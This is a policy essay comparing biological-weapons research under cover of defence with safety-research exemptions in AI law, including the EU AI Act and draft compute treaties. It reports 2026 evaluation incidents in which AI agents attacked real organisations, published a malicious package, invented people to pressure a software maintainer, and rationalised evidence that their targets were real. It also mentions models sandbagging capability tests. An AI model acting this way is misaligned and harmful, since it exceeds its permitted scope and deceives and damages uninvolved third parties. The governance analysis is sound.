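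The plans for Parker's new research centre did not support his assurance. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) records that all the centre's work was originally meant to be classified. At a 2004 lecture, the centre's deputy director summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark comments that the same words would describe a weapons programme.

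### The same experiment under different mandates

One Soviet experiment shows how little laboratory work can reveal about its purpose. Scientists at Vector, a Biopreparat institute, inserted genes from one virus into another that is widely used in vaccines. Alibek said this was preparation for a smallpox weapon and that the vaccine project was a cover, while Vector's officials said they had wanted a better vaccine. American army scientists were using closely related methods to develop vaccines, and one of them lectured on his work in Siberia to an audience that included Vector staff.

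Leitenberg has no doubt that the Soviet programme as a whole was offensive, but he concludes that one cannot tell from the two accounts alone what this experiment was for. He had studied the problem since 1970, when he found that his judgement of a piece of research depended largely on what he already knew or suspected about the country's programme, reasoning he admits is circular.

Suspicion can also make defensive research look offensive. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto examined 329 American military biotechnology projects from 1980 to 1986 and selected the 86 that seemed most offensive. They counted vaccine development as potentially useful for making new agents and for defeating other vaccines, so almost any vaccine project could have seemed offensive to them. Leitenberg repeatedly asked how they had chosen the 86 but could not get a fuller explanation.

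Most of the evidence that distinguishes the three programmes therefore comes from outside the experiments. The table compares RRL, the part of Project Coast that the BWC covered, with the other two programmes.

| Point | RRL | Biopreparat | American projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty of purpose | Officially protective, but staff testified to work on poisons for covert killings | Claimed civilian work while developing weapons | No evidence of a plan to attack anyone; legality disputed |
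| Who judged the purpose | Basson and the officers who relied on him | The Soviet state, which wanted the weapons | Government lawyers, with a White House-led review of Clear Vision |
| What outsiders could see | An apparently private laboratory with some real customers | Apparently civilian institutes, and from the 1990s some of the weapons sites | Almost nothing until the press reports of 2001 |
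| Who received the product | Police and covert operators, by Immelman's testimony | The Soviet military | The agencies that ordered the tests; no known transfer to users |

The American projects look much better on honesty than the others, but the evidence is incomplete because it comes largely from officials who were defending them. The CIA also had a poor record. It had once worked with army scientists on poisons for assassination, and in 1975 it emerged that the agency had kept germs and toxins that the president had ordered destroyed. This record gave outsiders a reason to want more than the agency's word about Clear Vision, though it does not show that the project had a hidden purpose.

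None of the three governments let an independent body judge the purpose of the work. American officials at least argued about the law, but their controls had gaps. Clarke said all the work had gone through legal review and consultation between agencies, yet the Pentagon had not told the White House about its germ factory. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council official responsible for biological weapons did not know about two of the three projects.

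All three programmes involved secrecy and work that a weapons developer could use, but neither is enough to prove a violation. The Soviet Union and South Africa also presented military laboratories as civilian ones. Even that is not conclusive, since a government might disguise a defensive laboratory to protect it from spies, but it deprives outsiders of the ordinary records they would need to check a claim that the work is defensive.

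Who receives a programme's products is more revealing, because a vaccine laboratory has no reason to give contaminated goods to police officers, and a threat study does not need to supply troops with weapons. But this evidence may appear too late to prevent harm. Immelman's list of poisons reached investigators in 1997, eight years after he compiled it.

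## What exemptions for AI safety research allow

Restrictions on AI raise a problem similar to one in biodefence, because people who study dangerous systems usually need to possess some. A safety research exemption is a clause that permits otherwise restricted AI work because it serves safety, defence or evaluation. The European Union's AI Act has no clause exactly like this, but its broader exclusions for research and national security cover some of the same work. A draft treaty published in 2025 would ban much more than the Act does and allow exceptions only by permit.

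### Why safety researchers need capable systems

To find out whether a new model can break into computer networks, a developer has to let it try, normally against a practice network. The version meant for the public is unsuitable for this test because its filters, called classifiers, block help with cyberattacks. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that it runs such tests without these safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training.

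Researchers also build flawed models on purpose. They might train one to hide a goal, then ask colleagues who do not know the goal to find it. If a law banned deceptive models without exception, nobody could legally run this experiment, and developers would have to rely on detection methods they had never tested on a known case. Small models are enough for early trials, but a method that works on them may fail on a model that is better at deception.

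Defence against misuse has similar needs. A developer building a filter to recognise cyberattacks needs realistic examples, which a capable model can conveniently generate. Security teams can also use such a model to find weaknesses in their own software before an attacker does.

### What EU law excludes

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains three exclusions that could cover AI safety research. Amendments in 2026 changed other parts of the article but not these exclusions.

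Paragraph 3 excludes AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors. It also applies only "in so far" as the purpose is military, so a system that is exempt when an army uses it could still be covered when a hospital does. Unlike the BWC's purpose test, paragraph 3 does not distinguish defence from attack, so it would exempt a system used only for planning attacks.

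Paragraph 6 excludes any system or model specifically built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a university built to study deception would probably qualify, but a commercial chatbot used in the same study would not, because it was built for customers. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, justifies the exclusion by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It also states that any other AI system remains subject to the law when researchers use it.

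Article 2 does not define "sole purpose", and companies usually have several purposes. A company that studies why its model deceives people might publish the results as science and also use them to improve its product.

Paragraph 8 instead depends on timing, excluding "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Until then, a team testing a model for dangerous abilities and a team trying to make the model more powerful are equally exempt. The work must still comply with other EU law, so a company could not use the exclusion to excuse hacking or a breach of data protection law. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

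A developer doesn't need a permit to rely on any of these paragraphs. It first judges for itself whether an exemption applies, though a regulator or court may later disagree. The Act's definitions also give weight to the developer's own account. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a user, or begins to use it itself in the EU, for its "intended purpose", which is the use the company intends, as described in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents.

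It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses internally but does not sell, which *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls an open question. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The question matters most when a company uses the model to help build its successor. A company could argue that it is still doing research before release, which paragraph 8 excludes. A regulator could reply that the company has put the model into service for its own use and must now show under paragraph 6 that the model's sole purpose is scientific.

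By contrast, Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. Because internal use itself triggers the duty, a developer has less to gain by calling that use research.

### What the draft treaties would permit

The international agreements are only proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a more detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone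 from building a system capable of destroying humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Their main limit is on the amount of computation that goes into training a model, which they count in arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after the developer had submitted its code and data.
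- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that amount.

Article IV(4) allows exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the coalition's technical body considers safe. An exception could permit training above the legal limit, under supervision. The United States and China could each veto it.

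The draft does not define "safety evaluation". Testing an existing model does not usually involve training a new one, and researchers could still run existing models, although any large group of chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The exception would therefore matter mainly to researchers who needed to train a model, for instance to give it a deliberate flaw or to bring out an ability that ordinary tests had missed.

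A developer who exceeded the limits without permission could not defend the work by claiming a safety purpose, because under Article II such work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Paragraph 6 of the EU law does almost the opposite by exempting models with a purely scientific purpose.

Article VIII of the draft restricts research according to its likely effect. It covers work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. A division of the technical body would decide whether to monitor or prohibit such work. The article has no exception for safety research. If somebody invented a way to make models more honest that also made them far cheaper to train, the division could prohibit it.

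Even if a new safety method had no such side effect, its inventor would need to get it onto an approved list before trying it at large scale, because training runs above 10²² operations could use only listed techniques. The draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research".

| Provision | Status | What it depends on | Who decides |
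|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Law | Purpose: exclusively military, defence or national security | The organisation first, then a regulator or court |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | Law | Purpose: solely scientific research and development | The developer first, then a regulator or court |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Law | Stage: before sale or use, and not in real-world conditions | The developer first, then a regulator or court |
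| Scher and colleagues, Article IV(4) | Proposal | A permit that can override the compute limit | The technical body, with an American and a Chinese veto |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | Proposal | The research's likely effect | The technical body's research division, with the same vetoes over changes |

### Where safety and capability research overlap

Safety research is difficult to exempt because some of it uses or improves the abilities that a restriction targets. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. These included deception, flattering users and obeying requests designed to get around a model's rules, according to Anthropic's full study. Claude's methods improved the models' scores on safety tests without making them less capable. The best methods also worked on tests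 that the researchers had withheld from Claude, and on models more than four times as large as those it had practised on.

The automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The company measured its own system, and a good test score does not guarantee honesty elsewhere. But the results suggest that a capable model can already do useful safety research.

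The same skills could make AI more powerful. Improving a model usually means proposing a change to its training, running an experiment and using the result to choose the next change, whether the goal is honesty or skill at programming. Pistillo points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. An automated safety researcher could therefore have abilities that warrant restriction even if its task deserves an exemption.

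An earlier project shows the overlap more clearly. Anthropic built agents, AI systems that work through many steps on their own, to investigate how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Anthropic found that the agents did better than human researchers. People may need this training technique to supervise systems more capable than themselves, but a developer could also use it to train stronger systems when human supervision is scarce. Anthropic wrote in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) that advanced models were already contributing to the development of their successors.

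The overlap is only partial, because a method that stops a model from flattering people doesn't necessarily make it better at anything dangerous. But the method may make the model easier to sell, so a company can have a commercial interest in safety research and still be sincere about it.

The overlap is unavoidable in tests of dangerous abilities, because testers find out whether a system can do something by letting it try. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it could do because the developers treated it as a trusted testing partner.

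According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

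Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved.

### Harm from misconfigured evaluations

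Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It had checked 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident. In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

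One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of data. A second published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company. A third broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

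Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but after finding a fourth incident, from January 2026, it concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5, which had published the package, had kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

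Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic or Irregular had a hidden aim. They wanted to measure what the models could do, and a purpose test would have given no reason to forbid this. The weak point was the test environment, and a purpose test does not cover whether a laboratory can contain its experiment.

A condition on how researchers work could have caught the problem, but it would need careful wording. Article 2 of the AI Act does not make clear whether a test designed as a simulation becomes "testing in real world conditions" if it reaches the internet by accident. In AISI's case, the internet access was deliberate but the attacks on real people were not.

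Most of what the public knows about both cases comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. When AISI published its report, it was also discussing a review with METR.

### Broad or narrow exemptions

The main argument for a broad exemption is that a narrow one could stop work that reduces risk. AISI was not looking for agents that invent people to deceive a stranger, and it might have missed this behaviour if the law had required it to leave the filters on. Such findings can also lead to improvements. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real situations, but without such a test it would not know whether the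 newer models were better.

Permits are also awkward for this kind of research because developers test models before release to learn what the models can do, so they cannot fully describe the danger in an application. Under MIRI's draft, either of two rival governments could block a project for reasons unrelated to safety. If the draft held back safety research, it would also make its restrictions harder to lift, since Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only after researchers have spent years successfully solving safety problems.

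Supporters of narrow exemptions can reply that safety researchers often want the most capable models with the fewest safeguards, so a broad exemption would remove controls where an accident could do the most damage. Research findings also spread. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a given ability level falls to a third every year. After four years at that rate, what now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², just above the 10²² at which the draft's monitoring begins. If exempt research produced such savings, it would gradually make the compute limit ineffective.

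Scher and colleagues also call reliance on automated safety research "an irresponsible gamble", because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or impossible to control, and making them more capable increases the danger. Anthropic's August results slightly weaken the first concern, since its agents made progress on ten known problems. But those problems came with tests of whether a change had worked, and researchers may have no comparable test for a system more intelligent than they are.

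A company could also use an exemption as cover for other work. It could describe almost any improvement to its models as safety research, because controlling a powerful model and making it useful involve many of the same techniques. The 2026 incidents are not examples of this.

The incidents support placing conditions on exempt testing more than they support shortening the list of permitted topics. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A law could require similar precautions without forbidding the tests. These precautions would do less to control research into new training methods, because a secure test environment cannot stop other developers from using a published method. The case for a narrow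 exemption is therefore stronger for that research, even when the researchers are sincere.

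## Which features of Project Coast could recur in AI research

The laboratories behind the 2026 incidents appear to have been honest about their aims. An exemption also has to work when laboratories are dishonest about theirs, and Project Coast is a detailed example of how a state set up such laboratories. Seven of its features could recur in AI research, some much more easily than others.

### Purpose, threat and category

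Basson wrote most of the surviving explanations of what Project Coast was for, and his superiors and auditors relied on them. The AI counterpart is a research director who signs a statement that a project is safety work. This feature is very likely to recur, because the EU AI Act already lets a developer judge first whether it is exempt. Relying on the director is usually harmless, since the director knows the project best, but outsiders would struggle to correct a false statement. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of US regulatory proposals, companies know far more about their research than a regulator does, and most projects probably mix safety and capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also considers it harder to distinguish safety research from capability research than to detect the computing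 power they use, though he relies partly on the AI Futures Project.

The SADF justified its programme by the fear of a Cuban chemical attack in Angola, for which Gould and Folb found no reliable evidence. An AI laboratory could similarly claim that a rival country or criminal hackers will soon have a dangerous ability, so it must build the ability first to study it. Such claims carry political weight, though they may also be true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that technology lobbyists apparently reversed a push for regulation in the US Congress by arguing that strict rules would help China. Some threat claims are easier to check in AI than they were in Angola, because anyone can test a model that a rival has released, but a claim about a secret foreign project would be as hard to check as the claim about Cuban chemical weapons.

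The promised benefit is uncertain as well. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. A laboratory could therefore exaggerate both the danger and its own contribution to reducing it.

The third feature is a ban that exempts a category of work, as De Klerk's order exempted incapacitating agents. Its AI counterpart is a rule that limits capability research but permits or rewards safety research. This is probably the most likely of the seven features to recur, because current proposals include such a category. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes encouraging companies to move resources from risky automated research to work that makes automation safer, including work on "boosting societal resilience". The AI Futures Project proposes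 requiring leading companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, for example 25 percent, for safety research. Under either plan, a company could gain by relabelling its existing work as safety work.

Supporters of a slowdown know about this problem. The AI Futures Project has also suggested letting only models at least nine months old help with AI research. It would like an exception for safety work, but would drop it if companies could exploit it too easily. *The Scramble*, an essay on preparing for a slowdown, lists as an open question how to limit capability gains from safety research.

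### Customers and owners

RRL looked like a research laboratory but supplied poisons to the police. An AI safety team could also supply a product department, an army or an intelligence agency. A company's safety team will almost certainly supply a product department, and this is usually desirable, because a method that stops models from deceiving people helps only when someone uses it in a real model. Delivery is worrying when the laboratory conceals it. For example, a team could obtain an exemption to study how models break into networks and then secretly give the resulting tool to an intelligence agency.

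The formal chain of command may not show whom the research is for, just as Basson's did not show everyone who could give him orders. An AI safety team could report to a safety board on paper while the head of products decided what it worked on each day.

Hidden ownership seems less likely at present. The SADF used front companies to get around an embargo and conceal its role, whereas an AI company can lawfully do most of the same research in its own name. Strict limits would make hidden ownership more likely. The AI Futures Project describes how a company could get around a rule reserving most of its computing power for outside customers by having one of those customers generate training data and send it back. A friendly outside laboratory could do the same under a safety exemption, much as Intramex acted as an intermediary between Delta G and Armscor. Baker and colleagues' verification methods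 might miss the arrangement because they focus on models, data and code and do not necessarily cover ownership.

### Staff and auditors

AI companies have a legitimate reason to limit what employees know, because competitors and foreign governments would like to steal their models. Some staff will therefore probably see only fragments of the work. But AI researchers are more outspoken than RRL's scientists were. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

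If AI agents carry out most of a project, perhaps only a handful of humans will know enough about it to object. But agents can also leave a complete record of their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes storing logs of AI systems' algorithm research where a trusted inspector can read them. If nobody tampered with the logs, an investigator could reconstruct an automated project more easily than the TRC reconstructed RRL's work.

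Project Coast's auditors checked signatures and budgets but did not count the poisons. The AI counterpart is an auditor who reads safety reports and spreadsheets but cannot run the models. Such limited audits are also likely, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, customers and internal needs. The same chips could be used for safety research in the morning and a new product in the afternoon, so a spreadsheet entry marked "safety" is weak evidence of how they were used. He also calculates from one leading company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. An auditor would therefore have to classify most of that company's computing.

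Running the models would not settle every question either, because a company might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project warns of this but thinks auditors could probably detect it.

The table lists traces that each feature could leave and explains how an honest laboratory might leave the same ones.

| Feature | What could be observed | Innocent explanation |
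|---|---|---|
| Purpose certified by the project's head | No outsider has ever rejected or changed a project's description | The descriptions were accurate |
| Untested threat claim | The claim has no date or detail that could prove it wrong | The evidence is real but secret |
| Category outside the ban | The same staff and code continue under a new name after a rule takes effect | The work served safety all along |
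| Operational customer | A product or military team sends requests and receives results | The team is repairing a fault |
| Hidden ownership | An undisclosed backer pays for the computing power | A donor wants privacy |
| Staff who see fragments | Researchers cannot say who uses their results | The laboratory fears theft |
| Auditors who see only paper | Auditors cannot choose which models or training runs to examine | The laboratory is protecting customers' data |

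### Where the comparison fails

Project Coast's owners, supervisors and customers all belonged to the same state, and some of them wanted to deceive outsiders. A national regulator supervising a private AI company has more reason to want the truth. The comparison is closer when governments have to trust one another, because a government could exempt its own military laboratory and mislead other countries about it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might deliberately undermine the search for AI chips on its own territory.

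Delivery would also be harder to detect in AI research. When Immelman gave someone a contaminated bottle, RRL had one bottle fewer, which an inspector could in principle have noticed. Anyone with access to a model can easily copy it and leave the original in place, so counting models would not reveal a delivery. An inspector would need prompt access to records of who opened the files and where they sent them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control, points out that finding a prohibited model after someone has copied it is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning.

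AI is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen such chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the level at which monitoring begins under their draft treaty in about a week, but would take about two years to reach its legal limit.

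A regulator could therefore probably detect a secret attempt to build a leading model but might easily miss a small experiment that brings out a dangerous ability in an existing one. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they admit that a leading model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without further training if its user gives it more computing time for each problem.

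AI companies also differ from RRL in their commercial motives. RRL's private contracts helped to hide its real work, while an AI company's main business is selling AI. A safety project can drift towards product development without anyone planning a deception, because managers give more staff and chips to whatever makes money. A search for a figure like Basson would miss this drift. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

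Other writers object to comparing AI with biology at all. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a short forum essay, argues that pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine has studied intensively, while AI could do harm through computers, infrastructure, courts or the economy. The essay adds that biology has established rules for laboratory safety and disease reporting, whereas AI had almost none at the time. That contrast has weakened since the EU and California adopted their laws. A reader replied below the essay that a difference between two fields matters only if the argument depends on it. The reader was right on this point, because an auditor who relies on one man's word can fail in either field.

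The comparison with Project Coast is weaker if AI has no equivalent of the weapons and delivery equipment that the BWC bans without an exception for protection. *Lessons for AI Governance*, a forum essay on the BWC, doubts that a complete ban on "AI weapons" is plausible because the term is so hard to define. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* goes further and denies that AI is a weapon, although it accepts that AI can improve existing ones. A reader of the forum essay replied that a system built to find and destroy targets on its own would plainly be an AI weapon. That is fair for such systems, but both defenders and attackers would want a model that can find weaknesses in software, so an inspector who found one would still have to ask who was going to use it.

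### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and describe no real group of laboratories. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories have a safety research exemption and that 5 percent of them are covers for other work. An inspector looks for two signs:

- Sign A is research on dangerous abilities. It appears in 80 percent of the covers and 40 percent of the honest laboratories.
- Sign B is an undeclared delivery of results to a product or military team. It appears in 50 percent of the covers and 2 percent of the honest laboratories.

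| Laboratories | Covers | Honest | Chance that one is a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exempt laboratories | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Those with sign A | 400 | 3,800 | About 9.5% |
| Those with both signs, if the signs are independent | 200 | 76 | About 72% |

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The odds of a cover start at 5 to 95. Sign A is twice as common among covers as among honest laboratories, so it doubles the odds. Sign B is 25 times as common, so it multiplies the odds by 25. The final odds are 250 to 95, a probability of about 72 percent.

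An inspector can learn much more from who receives a laboratory's results than from its experiments. Laboratories used as covers are more likely to study dangerous abilities than to hide who receives their results, but many honest laboratories also study dangerous abilities, to learn how to defend against them. Honest laboratories rarely have a reason to hide who receives their results, so that sign alone would raise the chance that a laboratory is a cover from 5 percent to about 57 percent.

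The figure of 72 percent assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that among both covers and honest laboratories, those that study dangerous abilities are no more likely than the rest to make undeclared deliveries. This may be wrong, since a laboratory that studies nothing dangerous may have nothing worth delivering in secret. In the extreme case, every laboratory with sign B also has sign A. Both signs would then appear in 250 covers and 190 honest laboratories, and the chance that a laboratory with both is a cover would be about 57 percent, the same as for sign B alone.

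Covers also have a reason to hide their deliveries. If they concealed nine out of ten, only 20 covers would still show both signs, compared with the same 76 honest laboratories, and the chance that a laboratory with both signs was a cover would fall to about 21 percent. The chance that a laboratory with sign A but not sign B was a cover would rise from 5 percent to about 9 percent, almost the same as if the inspector had never looked for deliveries.

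A badly written rule could do similar damage. Suppose the declaration form were so complicated that 10 percent of honest laboratories forgot to report something. Both signs would then appear in 380 honest laboratories, and the chance that a laboratory with both signs was a cover would drop to about 34 percent.

Of the 276 laboratories with both signs, 76 are honest, so even the original 72 percent would justify an inspection but not a punishment.

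### Design choices and their costs

The first choice is who certifies that a project deserves the exemption. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for this. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes that the convention has limited power to decide individual cases. An AI exemption could instead name a body with no stake in the project and require its approval before work began. This would delay honest researchers and require them to explain unpublished ideas to strangers. A cautious reviewer might also refuse unusual work.

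However, advance approval could help some researchers. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that the Act leaves very little room to study prohibited AI systems, even though such research may be necessary to make AI more trustworthy. Researchers could be liable for studying a prohibited system that someone else had built. With a decision in advance, they would at least know whether they could study it legally.

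The AI Futures Project proposes a way to avoid judging the purpose of research. Companies would reserve a share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. If a company used that share for capability research, it would pay for all of the work, but its competitors would benefit too. The required share would start low, perhaps at 5 percent, and rise if the system worked. The AI Futures Project admits that companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the findings less relevant to real products. For tests of dangerous abilities, confidential reviewers would be better supervision than publication, because a published method of attack would help attackers.

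Inspectors could measure how much computing an AI laboratory does, check who has access to its models and repeat a sample of the tasks it has declared. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to support such checks: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor traffic between them and sensors that measure their power use. They think a determined government could evade all three until engineers have developed them much further.

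Measurements of this kind can expose a laboratory's secrets. Daley fears a vicious circle in which a country restricts access for fear of spying, and its rivals become suspicious and demand more access. He suggests letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collect and keep, which would reduce the exposure but not remove it. A university group with a few chips might also be unable to afford the equipment and paperwork. A regulator could exempt groups below a certain size, but would then miss some of the small experiments that are already hard to detect.

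The worked example suggests giving priority to a record of who receives the results. An exempt laboratory could name its expected recipients at the start and declare any others later, including contractors and military agencies. The rule should allow declared deliveries to product teams, because a ban would keep safety improvements out of products. The main burden on honest researchers is paperwork when speed matters, such as when a team discovers a serious security flaw. The rule could let them send the repair immediately and declare it a few days later. The rule should also be short enough that honest laboratories rarely break it by accident. Military and intelligence agencies would probably resist being named.

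Staff also need a way to report concerns to someone outside both the laboratory and the organisation that pays for it. Lourens's warnings ended up with the generals in charge of Project Coast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year and suggests offering asylum to people who report violations by their own governments. Baker and colleagues are less sure how well such programmes work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A witness is more likely to come forward from a project with hundreds of staff than from one with five people and many AI agents, where inspectors would have to rely more on the agents' logs.

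Reporting channels can also harm honest researchers. A colleague with a grudge could make a false accusation, and an investigation could interrupt good work even if it found nothing. Scher and colleagues would go further by having American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and monitor their later employment. This would be a heavy burden on people who had useful skills but had done nothing wrong, and it might discourage others from entering safety research. Baker and colleagues prefer narrow, confidential reporting, which would let an employee describe a suspected violation to inspectors without revealing the laboratory's other secrets publicly.
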